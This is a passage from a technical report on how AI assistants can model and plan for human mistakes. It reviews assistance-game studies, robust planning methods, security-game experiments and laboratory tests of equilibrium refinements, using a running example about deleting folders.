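Search can also remove real mistakes from the predictions. Suppose the records show that 10% of instructions name the wrong folder, whichever plan the assistant chooses. Confirming first is then the best plan, at 7.8, compared with 7.6 for making the backup and 7 for acting at once. Applying the formula above with λ = 0.1 lowers the predicted error rate to 0.55% for acting at once, 1% for making the backup and 8.3% for confirming first. Acting at once then appears best, at 9.83. The formula again builds in the assumption that people take more care when more is at stake, even though the data show that they don't.

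A model trained to imitate people can also lose their mistakes. Jacob and colleagues note that some chess models of weaker players seem to play better than those players when the models usually choose the most likely move, because this averages away each player's individual mistakes. In the folder example, a model that always chose the most likely instruction would never name the wrong folder. The designer needs to keep the full probabilities, or the assistant will have no reason to plan for mistakes.

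### How well the assistants helped

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the reward-maximising models the worst. The imitation model trained on all sessions predicted actions most accurately but did not produce the best assistant. An assistant's training depends on where the simulated person's actions lead over a whole game, so a model that predicts each action slightly less well can still produce a better assistant.

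This comparison may favour piKL, since three of the eight test partners were piKL models. All the imitation and piKL models also came from the same 18 sessions. Only the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all sessions was tested with real people, so that study does not show whether people would have done worse with an assistant trained with an imitation model.

In simulation, this assistant reduced the number of blocks the simulated person placed or broke by 27%, from 245 to 179, and built about a quarter of the house. A supervised baseline reduced that number by only four. It had first learned to predict a builder's actions in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goal, and then learned to copy the experienced player's assistance.

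Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert, in varying order and after a practice round. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating for helpfulness was 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the supervised baseline and 4.0 for the expert. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, if someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others that were wrong for the same reason.

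The results show that a model based on very little human data can be good enough to train a useful assistant. But the baseline was weak because it had only nine sessions of expert assistance to copy. Mistakes in the task are also easy to fix, since either player can break a wrong block and replace it. The assistant cannot ask questions, so the study does not test when it should confirm an instruction before doing something irreversible.

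### Learning while helping

An assistant can also learn as it works, without starting from a model of the person. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. The game lasts T rounds, and the goal may change in each one. In every round, the person and the assistant each act once and earn a shared reward between 0 and 1.

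Their measure, assistance regret, compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned over the same rounds:

regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned)

They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the limit they proved for efficient methods. Their algorithms keep regret from growing faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero and, over time, the players earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would earn. If the players agree beforehand on a code that the person can use to announce a new plan, regret grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

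The person's algorithm computes plans for both players and follows the person's part, rarely changing plans. For each action the person might take, the assistant runs a separate learning process that tries different responses and favours those that earn more reward. Because the person's plan is stable, the assistant has time to adapt to it.

The 63% limit comes from the difficulty of choosing what each signal should mean. Suppose the person has k signals and each response by the assistant suits some set of goals. The best plan uses the k responses that together suit the most goals. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best result is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Reaching 1 − 1/e is possible because each extra response adds less when the others already suit many of the same goals.

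The guarantee requires the person to run the prescribed algorithm and carry out its choices without mistakes. It also assumes that the sequence of goals is fixed in advance, which would not hold if the person's requests changed in response to the assistant's work. If the goals can depend on what the players have done, the shortfall from the full value of the best pair may never shrink. With three goals and two signals, for example, it can stay at or above one sixth of a point per round.

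The assistant's own algorithm requires less information, only the actions available to the assistant and the reward that followed each one. But with a real person, the assistant might not learn the reward until much later, when someone looks for a missing file. It would also have to try acting immediately on real folders to learn how often that goes wrong.

### Limits of the records

A model of a person can learn only from what its records contain. Yang and colleagues point out that training an assistant with such a model can make this problem worse, because an assistant that searches for the highest reward has an incentive to exploit the model's flaws. It may steer the game into situations that never came up between people, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

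One remedy for small samples is to train a network to play nearly optimally in many different kitchens in the game Overcooked, then adjust it to fit the human data. That leaves the human data for learning how people differ from good play, rather than the basics of the task. In simulated tests, this produced models that worked in new kitchens, and assistants trained with them did better than assistants trained with models based on imitation alone. Assistants trained with ordinary imitation models did even worse than those trained with copies of themselves. The method assumes that people are closer to optimal than to random, which may be false for the mistakes that matter most.

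People may also change once they have an assistant. Solo and assisted play differed only slightly in the Minecraft data, but those data come from short sessions with few people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a larger change among people checking facts. Their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two rounds of experiments, and AI assistance that had helped them in the first round no longer made a significant difference. A model based on the first round would have overestimated how much help they needed.

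Assistance may also make people worse at a task. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Bianchi, Zou and Zhou report two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. People did worse on their own afterwards if the assistant had told them their next action, and better if it had explained the current state of the problem. These are correlations, so people who were struggling may have asked for the next action more often. Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly updating the model of the person with new recordings of people using the current assistant. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) instead includes the person's learning in the model, so the assistant can plan for it.

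Rare mistakes are harder to learn about. In the folder example, 32 correct instructions in a row would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1/11 and therefore that making the backup is better than confirming. The plan that deletes every copy, where a wrong instruction lowers the payoff by 1,000, is better than confirming only if the error rate is below about 0.2%. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 1,500 correct instructions in a row.

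Researchers sometimes also remove bad performances from the records. Carroll and colleagues left out games in which two people together scored less than about what one could have scored alone. This makes sense if some paid participants weren't trying, but a real assistant will also have to work with people who are distracted.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore wrote tests for situations that recordings might not include, such as when the partner stands still or blocks the way to something the assistant needs, or when objects are in unusual places. None of the assistants they trained in Overcooked scored above 65%, although a hand-designed program scored 75% or more in every category.

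Training with more varied partners had mixed results. Starting the training games from many different moments in the human recordings improved the test scores, but the assistants' average reward with simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so a designer who looked only at average reward would have had no reason to make this change.

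## Preparing for many kinds of people at once

If a designer cannot tell which model of the person is right, they can look for a plan that does tolerably well under all of them. The table applies this approach to the folder example with three people from the earlier sections. One slips once in a hundred instructions whatever the assistant does, one follows the logit rule with λ = 0.1, and one comes from a population in which 22% of people name a folder at random.

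| Assistant's plan | Slips 1% of the time | Logit rule | 22% choose at random | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 9.70 | 8.58 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Act with a partial backup | 9.76 | 8.00 | 7.32 | 7.32 |
| Confirm first | 7.98 | 7.10 | 7.78 | 7.10 |

Each plan is the best in exactly one column, so a designer who relies on a single model could end up with any of them. The backup plan has the highest minimum. It falls short of the best plan by 0.58 if the logit rule is right and by 0.46 if the random-chooser model is right, a modest loss for not having to know which model is correct. The case for choosing it is strongest when the designer has few records of the people the assistant will serve, or when a mistake is hard to undo.

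### Worst case, bounded error and regret

Write H for the set of people the assistant might meet. Worst-case planning, also called maximin, chooses the plan r with the highest guaranteed value:

max over r of min over h in H of J(h, r)

If H includes someone who always names the wrong folder, the three plans guarantee −20, −14 and 6, so the assistant should confirm first.

A less extreme approach limits H to people whose error rate is at most some bound. Each plan then does worst with a person at the bound. With a bound of 5%, the backup guarantees 8.8, acting at once 8.5 and confirming 7.9. With a bound of 15%, confirming guarantees 7.7, the backup 6.4 and acting at once 5.5. The best choice switches from the backup to confirming at a bound of 1/11, the same threshold as when the error rate was known.

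The bound applies to each plan separately, so there is no need to assume that people take more care when more is at stake. With a bound of 5%, the plan that deletes every copy of the folder guarantees only −40, although it looked excellent under quantal response. The bound can come from data, and at 95% confidence, 32 correct instructions in a row are again enough to favour the backup over confirming.

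Minimax regret uses a different standard. The regret of a plan with a given person is the difference between what it earns and what the best plan for that person would have earned. The designer picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

min over r of max over h in H of [ max over r′ of J(h, r′) − J(h, r) ]

With a bound of 15% on the error rate, minimizing the largest regret favours the backup, whereas worst-case planning favours confirming. The backup's regret is largest with a person who errs 15% of the time, where it earns 1.3 less than confirming. Confirming has its largest regret, 2, with a person who never errs. Regret favours the backup until the bound passes 2/11, or about 18%. Worst-case planning ignores the time that confirmations waste for careful people, because they are never the worst case.

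That result assumes each person errs equally often under all three plans. Suppose instead that someone might err 15% of the time when there is a backup but never when the assistant acts at once. The largest regret then rises to 3.6 for the backup plan but only to 2.3 for confirming, so both standards recommend confirming.

### Why the worst case misleads when the person wants to help

Planning for the worst case makes sense against an enemy. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best move is the one that hurts the machine most, so a skilled opponent would choose it. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) defend their worst-case assumption partly on the ground that the other player is an adversary.

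A person who shares the assistant's payoff has every reason to avoid the worst case, but if H includes everyone, it includes someone who names the wrong folder, looks at its contents and still approves the deletion. Asking for confirmation doesn't protect against that mistake, so the only safe plan is never to delete anything.

Researchers face the same problem when they train an assistant against computer-generated partners designed to be difficult. Such a partner can lower the score most easily by ruining the task on purpose. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and describes several attempts to prevent it, such as making the situations an agent meets with its usual partner resemble those it meets with others. At least one earlier remedy failed in the study's tests.

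Sabotage can also arise from methods that produce a diverse set of partners by rewarding each one for working badly with the rest. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured this sabotage in a simple movement game with a boundary by counting how often games between mismatched partners ended early. A method that simulated new situations from both matched and mismatched play produced less sabotage than two earlier methods, with eight agents per method. Practicing with partners that fail on purpose may do little to prepare an assistant for people who make honest mistakes.

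### Tests against people in security games

The longest series of experiments testing robust plans with real people comes from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, whose software helped schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. In the group's games, a defender randomly assigns a few guards to a larger number of targets. The attacker usually sees the probability that each target has a guard before choosing which target to attack. A computer planned the defence, and paid volunteers played the attacker. Most games had three guards and eight targets. The researchers scored each plan by the defender's average expected payoff, given the targets people chose.

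COBRA, the 2010 method, assumes that the attacker may pick any target whose expected payoff is within ε of the best one, and plans for whichever of these is worst for the defender. At ε = 0, this means planning for a perfect attacker, and when ε is large enough, it becomes pure worst-case planning. COBRA can also allow for attackers who have seen few patrols and assume the guards are spread evenly. It was tested with 218 people in 2,960 games. In one set of payoffs, with attackers who knew the exact probabilities, a version of COBRA averaged −0.33, compared with −2.19 for the plan that assumes a perfect attacker. In another set, the plan that assumes a perfect attacker did significantly better.

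Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, then compared robust plans with a quantal response plan, which is the best response to an attacker who follows the logit rule. At least 80 people played each game. The quantal response plan beat pure worst-case planning in all seven sets of payoffs and beat COBRA in five. Worst-case planning usually had the best result against the single most damaging attacker, but it did not take advantage of people's preferences among the targets.

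COBRA's weakness was its sharp cutoff between plausible and implausible mistakes. In one game, the attacker stood to gain only 1 or lose 10 by attacking a certain target. COBRA treated that attack as implausible and guarded the target at most 5% of the time, but about 10% of people attacked it.

MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues introduced in 2012 in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaces the cutoff with a sliding limit. If the attacker chooses a worse target than the best available, the defender may lose at most β times what the attacker loses:

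defender's loss ≤ β × attacker's loss

With β = 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as worst-case planning, and with a very large β it plans for a perfect attacker. The researchers set β to 1 without tuning it. MATCH did significantly better than the quantal response plan in 42 of 100 new sets of payoffs and worse in six. The whole study, including four older sets of payoffs, covered 363 people and 8,823 games.

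MATCH may have won some games because λ was badly chosen, so the researchers refitted λ for 15 of the games it had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that the λ for one game is a poor guide to the λ for another. MATCH still won eight of the 15 and lost none, but the test favoured it because it included only games MATCH had already won.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) calls MATCH the best algorithm up to 2013. That year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, put the model-based approach ahead again. Their model, SUQR, keeps the logit rule but replaces a target's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

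appeal of a target = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number. The weights came from 33 people playing ten games. Under these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters people as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points, however large the reward is.

Nguyen and colleagues ran 11,102 games with 547 people. They also tested MATCH with the new measure of appeal and a tuned β. They repeated the test with 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and tried a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards. The table shows the number of sets of payoffs in which one plan did significantly better than the other.

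| Robust plan against model-based plan | Robust better | No clear difference | Model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case against quantal response (λ = 0.55) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| COBRA against quantal response (λ = 0.55) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| MATCH against quantal response | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| MATCH against quantal response, λ refitted | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| MATCH against SUQR | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Improved MATCH against SUQR | 3 | 14 | 5 |
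| MATCH against SUQR, intelligence experts | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| MATCH against SUQR, 24 targets | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| MATCH against SUQR, 24 targets, weights refitted | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Neither approach was better in general. A robust plan with a sensible limit beat a plan based on a poor model but lost to one based on a better model. SUQR's lead shrank when its weights came from different people or a smaller game, and grew again once the researchers refitted them. This suggests that robustness is most useful before there is data from the people and the task at hand. Pure worst-case planning did badly even here, where the other player was an opponent.

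This may not carry over well to an assistant. The MATCH and SUQR experiments mostly used payoffs in which the attacker's gains tended to be the defender's losses, so an attacker's mistake could help the defender. In the folder example, every mistake lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount.

That difference removes MATCH's protection. When the players share a payoff, their losses are equal, so the limit with β = 1 holds automatically. Acting at once and making the backup then score equally under MATCH, as if the person never erred. To restore the protection, a designer would have to set β below 1. For the folders, this ranks the options the same way as capping the error rate at 1 − β, so the top choice is the backup at β = 0.95 and confirming at β = 0.85.

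COBRA does worse. If ε is between 24 and 30, it selects acting at once, because the only mistake it rules out as too large is the one with a loss of 30. It would rate the plan that deletes every copy at 10 for any ε below 1,000. COBRA guards against the worst of the mistakes it allows for, but like quantal response, it assumes that people avoid the ones with the largest losses.

### Training with varied partners

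When a task is too large for these calculations, researchers can prepare an assistant by training it with many different partners. DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced an early method, Fictitious Co-Play, in 2021. It trains several AI players, saves copies of them at different stages of learning, and then trains the assistant with all the copies, including the less skilled early ones. Assistants trained this way worked well with people in Overcooked, even though the training used no human data.

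Training an assistant with a random partner in each game usually differs from worst-case planning, because the assistant learns to maximise its average score. The mix of partners is therefore an assumption about how common each kind of person is. If the three people in this section's first table are equally common, the backup averages 8.36 and acting at once averages 8.31. If the logit person is twice as common as each of the others, acting at once has the higher average.

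Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, object that the variety in Fictitious Co-Play comes from partially trained networks, whose logic differs from a person's. They give their simulated partners human physical limits instead. A partner takes 80–110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60–80 to act, then needs 120–150 to recover before starting a new action. It must hold each input for at least 80 milliseconds. It notices a change in speed or tilt only when the change is large enough relative to the last value it noticed. Each partner has its own average delays and sensitivity, and learns to do as well as it can within them.

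The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The assistant controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone or override the other. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how safely and accurately the spacecraft lands and how much fuel it uses.

Simmons and colleagues trained assistants with 45 constrained partners and compared these assistants with ones trained by three other methods. Fictitious Co-Play used 15 AI players at three levels of skill. Population-based training used a pool of 46 AI players, each learning with the 45 others. The third method trained the assistant and a single partner together. Ten assistants from each method then played with 15 partners of each kind, almost all of them new to the assistants, for a total of 96,000 games.

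| Assistant trained with | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Constrained partners only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 203.4 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | 192.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 182.6 |
| One co-trained partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | 173.5 |

Only the assistants trained with constrained partners scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that much of this improvement occurred because constrained partners are the hardest for every assistant to work with, so the other kinds are easier by comparison. When the new method was compared with each alternative on the same partners, of kinds that neither had trained with, it matched population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play and outperformed only training with a single co-trained partner.

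How well the new method compares therefore depends on which partners are counted. Averaged over all four kinds, it scores 250.8 and population-based training scores 251.7, which is practically a tie. With the hardest kind, the new method leads Fictitious Co-Play by about 21 points and population-based training by 10.5, though the 10.5-point lead could be chance. The new method also had the advantage of training with that kind of partner.

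Simmons and colleagues compared the simulated partners' play with that of twenty volunteers, all new to the game, who played it alone. Constrained partners were closer to people than unconstrained ones on 15 of 22 measures. People held a side thruster for 299 milliseconds on average, compared with 280 for constrained partners and 47 for unconstrained ones. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, more than twice as long as the constrained partners.

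The pool also varies less than real players do. Some people landed reliably and others hardly ever did, so people's average scores had a standard deviation of 211, compared with 50 for the constrained partners. An assistant trained with this pool gets little practice with the people who need the most help. People also make mistakes for reasons other than slow reactions and coarse perception. Every partner knows that the goal is to land between the flags, so the training includes nothing like a person who is mistaken about what a folder contains.

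As of October 2026, Simmons and colleagues had not yet tested the assistants with people. They plan a study in which 100 participants play alone and with assistants built with all four methods. It should show whether scores with simulated partners predict scores with people, which researchers often assume but rarely check.

### Adapting to the partner's skill

An assistant that prepares for many kinds of people can still treat them differently. Suppose half of the users give a wrong instruction 1% of the time and the other half 20%. The best single plan is to confirm first, which has an average value of 7.79. If the assistant could tell the two groups apart, it would make a backup for the careful users and confirm first with the rest, raising the average to 8.68.

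Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, built an assistant along these lines for Overcooked. One part selects one of five or six modes of play based on how the game unfolds, and another chooses the individual moves. During training, a bonus for making the modes distinct keeps them from all becoming the same. This assistant and one trained in the style of Fictitious Co-Play practised with the same 16 simulated partners, which varied in skill and style.

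With new simulated partners, the adaptive assistant scored higher in all five kitchens, for instance 141 against 91 in one and 60 against 51 in another. It also did better when its partner was a model trained to imitate people. Since the training partners were the same, the gain came from how the assistant used their variety.

Twenty-four people then played with the adaptive assistant and with HiPT, an earlier assistant that also switches between modes. Average scores were higher with the adaptive assistant in every kitchen, by 30% to 75%. Ahmad and colleagues did not include the Fictitious Co-Play assistant in this test, although it had outscored HiPT in four of the five kitchens in simulation. The study therefore does not show whether people would do better with an assistant that switches modes than with a simpler one trained on the same partners.

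Adapting is also easier in a kitchen, where a badly timed move wastes only a few seconds, than with folders. With folders, it makes sense for the assistant to start with the plan for careless users and relax it as the user keeps giving correct instructions.

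## Do people make and expect mistakes as the refinements assume?

Equilibrium refinements assume that players react sensibly to mistakes and that each mistake is an isolated accident. Economists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory.

### Selten's Horse

Selten's 1975 paper included a three-player game that others later named Selten's Horse. Player 1 passes the move to either Player 2 or Player 3. If Player 2 gets the move, they can stop the game or pass the move to Player 3. If Player 3 gets the move, they choose left or right without knowing who passed it to them. The table gives the payoffs to Players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

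| What happens | Player 3 goes left | Player 3 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hands the move to Player 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 passes the move to Player 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Player 2 stops | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In one kind of equilibrium, Player 1 gives the move to Player 3, who goes right. This is an equilibrium only if Player 2 plans to stop at least a third of the time, because otherwise Player 1 would do better by giving Player 2 the move. But since Player 3 will go right, Player 2 would get 4 by passing and only 1 by stopping. The plan to stop makes no sense, and it can be part of an equilibrium only because Player 2 never has to carry it out. Selten's test therefore rules this equilibrium out. In the perfect equilibria, Player 1 gives the move to Player 2, Player 2 stops, and Player 3 plans to go left at least three quarters of the time. Everyone gets 1, less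 than any of them gets in the equilibrium that fails the test.

Selten helped design the largest experiment on this game and worked on it until his death. In Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), *Taming Selten's Horse with Impulse Response*, 378 people played at the University of Magdeburg. In each round, a computer played the game 100 times, and each person chose how many of those plays would go each way at their own decision point. Some people met new partners every round, while others stayed in the same group of three.

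| Partners | People | Rounds | Imperfect outcome | Perfect outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing, short sessions | 162 | 50 | 37% | 17% |
| Changing, long sessions | 162 | 111–230 | 41% | 16% |
| Fixed, long sessions | 54 | 111–230 | 73% | 10% |

The imperfect outcome was much more common than the imperfect equilibrium. All three players' plans matched that equilibrium only about 16% of the time in the fixed groups and about 3% in the other groups, because Player 2 rarely planned to stop often enough. Player 2's most common plan was to always pass the move on, which is the sensible reaction to a Player 3 who usually goes right. So people often reacted sensibly where Selten's argument requires it, but the outcome he predicted did not follow.

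Many people in the role of Player 1 found a way to play that was better than either equilibrium. In the long sessions with changing partners, they tended to hand the move to each of the other players about half the time. If Player 2 always passes and Player 3 always goes right, the three players earn 3.5, 3 and 1 on average, so none of them does worse than in the perfect equilibrium. Player 3 has no reason to change, because going left would earn only 0.5.

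Neugebauer and colleagues expected people to reach the perfect equilibrium with practice. They simulated learners who shift their plan by one percentage point per round towards whatever would have been best in the previous round. Starting from an even split, they reach the perfect equilibrium after 165 rounds. Most groups' play stayed close to this simulation in the 50-round sessions, which suggested that people needed more time. But in the longer sessions with changing partners, the perfect outcome fell from 19% of plays in the first 50 rounds to 15% in the last 50. In the fixed groups, play often moved towards the imperfect outcome. A model in which people favour options that have paid well before fit 15 of these 18 groups better.

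Quantal response also leads to the perfect equilibrium in this game, but only once the precision λ reaches about 18. The highest estimate of λ for any stage of the experiment was 1.65, from the first ten rounds in the fixed groups, where it fell to 1.17 by the last ten. Level-k predictions never converge, because from level 2 on they repeat every five levels.

A smaller experiment gave similar results. Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, had 96 people in Cyprus make one choice per round and take turns in all three roles. Player 2's payoff in the imperfect outcome was mistakenly set to 3 instead of 2, which does not change the equilibrium predictions. With the moves in their original order, the imperfect outcome arose in 241 of 784 plays and the perfect one in 120. Player 2 passed 74% of the time. With a λ of about 0.7, in the units of the table above, the logit rule matched how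 often each player chose each option to within about five percentage points.

Both experiments test Selten's definition severely, because the equilibrium it rejects gives everyone a higher payoff. An assistant and a person with the same payoff don't have to choose between a perfect equilibrium and a higher payoff, since at least one of their best pairs of plans is always perfect. The results therefore show that being perfect is not enough to make people choose an equilibrium, but not that people would avoid a perfect one in an assistance game.

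### Making the trembles smaller

In *Approximate Truth of Perfectness*, Berninghaus, Güth and Li (2012) built slips into another three-player game and tested whether play approached the perfect equilibrium as the slips became rarer. Each of the 135 students they recruited in Jena filled an urn with 27 balls of two colours, and a random draw decided the student's action. The experimenters fixed one, three or nine balls of each colour, so every action had a minimum probability of about 4%, 11% or 33%.

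At all three levels, a rational player who expects the others to be rational should give every free ball to the action in the perfect equilibrium. The table shows the share of free balls that people gave to that action in their first game.

| Minimum probability of each action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 27% | 87% |
| 11% | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| 4% | 23% | 21% | 83% |

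Player 3 came fairly close to the prediction, and had the easiest choice, since the alternative to the predicted action is never better, whatever the others do. Players 1 and 2 had to work out that Player 3 would see this, and Player 1 also had to predict Player 2's response. Berninghaus and colleagues report that Player 3 moved closer to the prediction as the slips became rarer, but their figures include the balls that players could not choose, and there is no such trend among the free balls.

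They concluded that such refinements are "only philosophically but not psychologically appealing". They also acknowledged that their game was a worst case. Like Selten's Horse, it had another equilibrium that paid every player more, with payoffs of 15, 10 and 15 euros instead of 5 each.

### Do stricter refinements predict better?

Other refinements restrict what a player may believe after an unexpected message. *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990) tested six such refinements with students and technical staff in the United States. A sender learned which of two types they were and sent one of three messages. A receiver saw the message but not the type, and chose one of three actions. An instruction to an assistant has a similar structure, with the person's goal as the type, although the sender and receiver in these games had different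 payoffs.

Sequential equilibrium is the least strict refinement, allowing any belief about who sent a surprising message. The intuitive criterion adds that the receiver should not attribute the message to a type that could only lose by sending it. Under divinity, the receiver must suspect the type that would gain from the message in more cases at least as much as before, and under universal divinity the receiver must suspect only that type. "Never a weak best response" rules out more beliefs, and stability requires an equilibrium to survive every small tremble.

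Each refinement had its own game with two equilibria, of which only one passed its test. The other passed all the less strict tests. These are the results from the last five of ten rounds:

| Refinement tested | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divine | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universally divine | 37% | 32% | 31% |
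| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stable | 56% | 6% | 38% |

No refinement predicted well in all the games, so the results don't show that people follow the refinements up to a certain level of strictness. Both equilibria in the divinity game satisfy the intuitive criterion, but people reached one or the other only 53% of the time. In every game, the equilibrium that passes the refinement being tested is also the stable one, and people reached it between 20% and 73% of the time, depending on the game. More practice helped in some games. In a few sessions that continued for 20 rounds, people reached the sequential equilibrium 97% of the time in the last ten rounds and the intuitive one every time, but the universally divine one only 23% of the time.

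Most of the departures came from senders. In each of these six games, both equilibria required the two types of sender to send the same message, but senders often chose whichever equilibrium message was better for their own type. Receivers rarely chose an action that was bad whatever they believed. An assistant is in the receiver's position, so it has to predict the sender, whose behaviour the refinements described less well.

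Banks and colleagues also compared the senders' choices with simple rules, such as picking the message with the best worst case or treating all the receiver's actions as equally likely. None of the rules explained the departures, but when they all pointed to the same message, senders chose it more than 80% of the time. This gives designers a reason to prefer plans in which the person's part is also the obvious thing to do. Giving the right instruction in the folder example is obvious in this way, but making one paperclip and one staple to signal near-indifference probably isn't.

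### How people learn after seeing a mistake

Quantal response and level-k can predict the same final equilibrium but different behaviour before people reach it. In a 2014 analysis of a game with this property, Breitmoser and colleagues found that people moved from level 1 to level 2 and then to equilibrium play as they gained experience, as level-k predicts. They went back to level 1 when they saw an opponent depart from equilibrium. In the long run, the model predicts 3% of people at level 0, 17% at level 1, 38% at level 2 and 43% playing the equilibrium.

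In a 2010 draft of the study, Breitmoser and colleagues had reached a more mixed conclusion. People followed the quantal response path when they played repeatedly in much the same setting, but level-k reasoning tended to dominate when they also faced new settings. The choice between the two models may therefore depend on how varied an assistant's tasks are, as well as on the statistical method.

The return to level 1 conflicts with the refinements' assumption that players keep trusting each other's rationality after a surprise. If people react this way to an assistant, one strange action could make them stop expecting it to interpret their instructions sensibly. They might then avoid signals that rely on sensible interpretation, even if the assistant would still understand those signals.

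### One mistake makes another more likely

In games with several players, it can be hard to distinguish a mistake from a preference. Someone who gives up money may be careless, or may want another player to have it. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, avoided this problem by having 225 people in the United Kingdom choose only between sums of money for themselves. In nine rounds, they chose between two amounts, such as £0.95 and £1.05. In 27 more rounds, they first chose one of two boxes, then one of the two amounts in that box. Choosing the box without the highest amount counts as an off-path move, because it rules out the best payment.

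People took the lower of two amounts 2.4% of the time in the simple rounds, and chose the wrong box 5.7% of the time. After choosing the wrong box, they took the lower amount in it about 12.7% of the time, over ten percentage points more often than in the simple rounds. After choosing the right box, they took the lower amount 1.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the simple rounds.

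The chance of a second mistake depended heavily on how much money the first one lost. It hardly rose when choosing the wrong box lost almost nothing, but it rose by about 23 percentage points when the loss was £1.

The main reason seems to be that people differ in how careful they are. Most never took the lower amount, while a minority did so repeatedly. People who made more mistakes in the simple rounds also chose the wrong box more often (a correlation of 0.64) and then made more mistakes within the box they had chosen (0.71). An off-path move is therefore evidence about how careful the player is, which the refinements ignore when they treat slips as independent.

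Some people may have chosen the wrong box deliberately. People chose the wrong box more often when the smaller amount inside was relatively high. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that these people were protecting themselves against taking the lower amount by mistake later. Selten's definition allows for this kind of caution about one's own slips, but quasi-perfect equilibrium does not. Such caution would make sense only for someone who expected to err more than 16.7% of the time at the next step, but the error rate in the simple rounds was at most 4.4% for any pair of amounts. Some people may instead have just compared the wrong numbers.

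Mistakes became rarer as they became more costly, as quantal response assumes. But the two amounts differed by at most £1.20, so the experiment cannot show how careful people are when a mistake would destroy a month's work.

### What people expect of others

Another 225 people predicted these choices and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They expected people to make mistakes in 14% of the simple rounds and to choose the wrong box 17% of the time, but the actual rates were 2.4% and 5.7%. They also expected the error rate to fall more steeply with the cost of a mistake than it did, largely because they greatly overestimated how often people would make mistakes when two amounts were close.

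Observers made the opposite error about repeated mistakes. After seeing someone choose a wrong box, they raised their estimate of another mistake by only 4.3 percentage points, less than half the real increase. Gonçalves and colleagues found that observers' predictions responded to the choice of box only about one ninth as much as they should have.

About 13% of the observers, whom Gonçalves and colleagues call "perfection believers", always said there was no chance that anyone would choose the wrong box. When asked to suppose that someone had, they still did not expect that person to make more mistakes afterwards. Their predictions are close to what Selten's approach assumes, and were among the least accurate about what would happen after a first mistake.

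A designer who relies on intuition could make the same errors. They would expect too many mistakes from people in general, too few from someone who has just made one, and too much extra care when the stakes are high. The expectation of extra care made the plan to delete every copy of the folder look good.

Experience may help people learn from others' mistakes. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, found that expert players of sequential games inferred an opponent's weakness from that opponent's earlier play and exploited it. But the observers in the box experiment were predicting strangers' choices and had no earlier play to learn from.

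### An assistant that keeps track of errors

The folder example shows how much repeated errors can matter. Suppose 10% of people give a wrong instruction 20% of the time, and everyone else does so 1% of the time. With a new user, the assistant should expect an error rate of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9%. If the user then gives a wrong instruction, Bayes' rule gives

chance that this user is error-prone = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009) ≈ 69%

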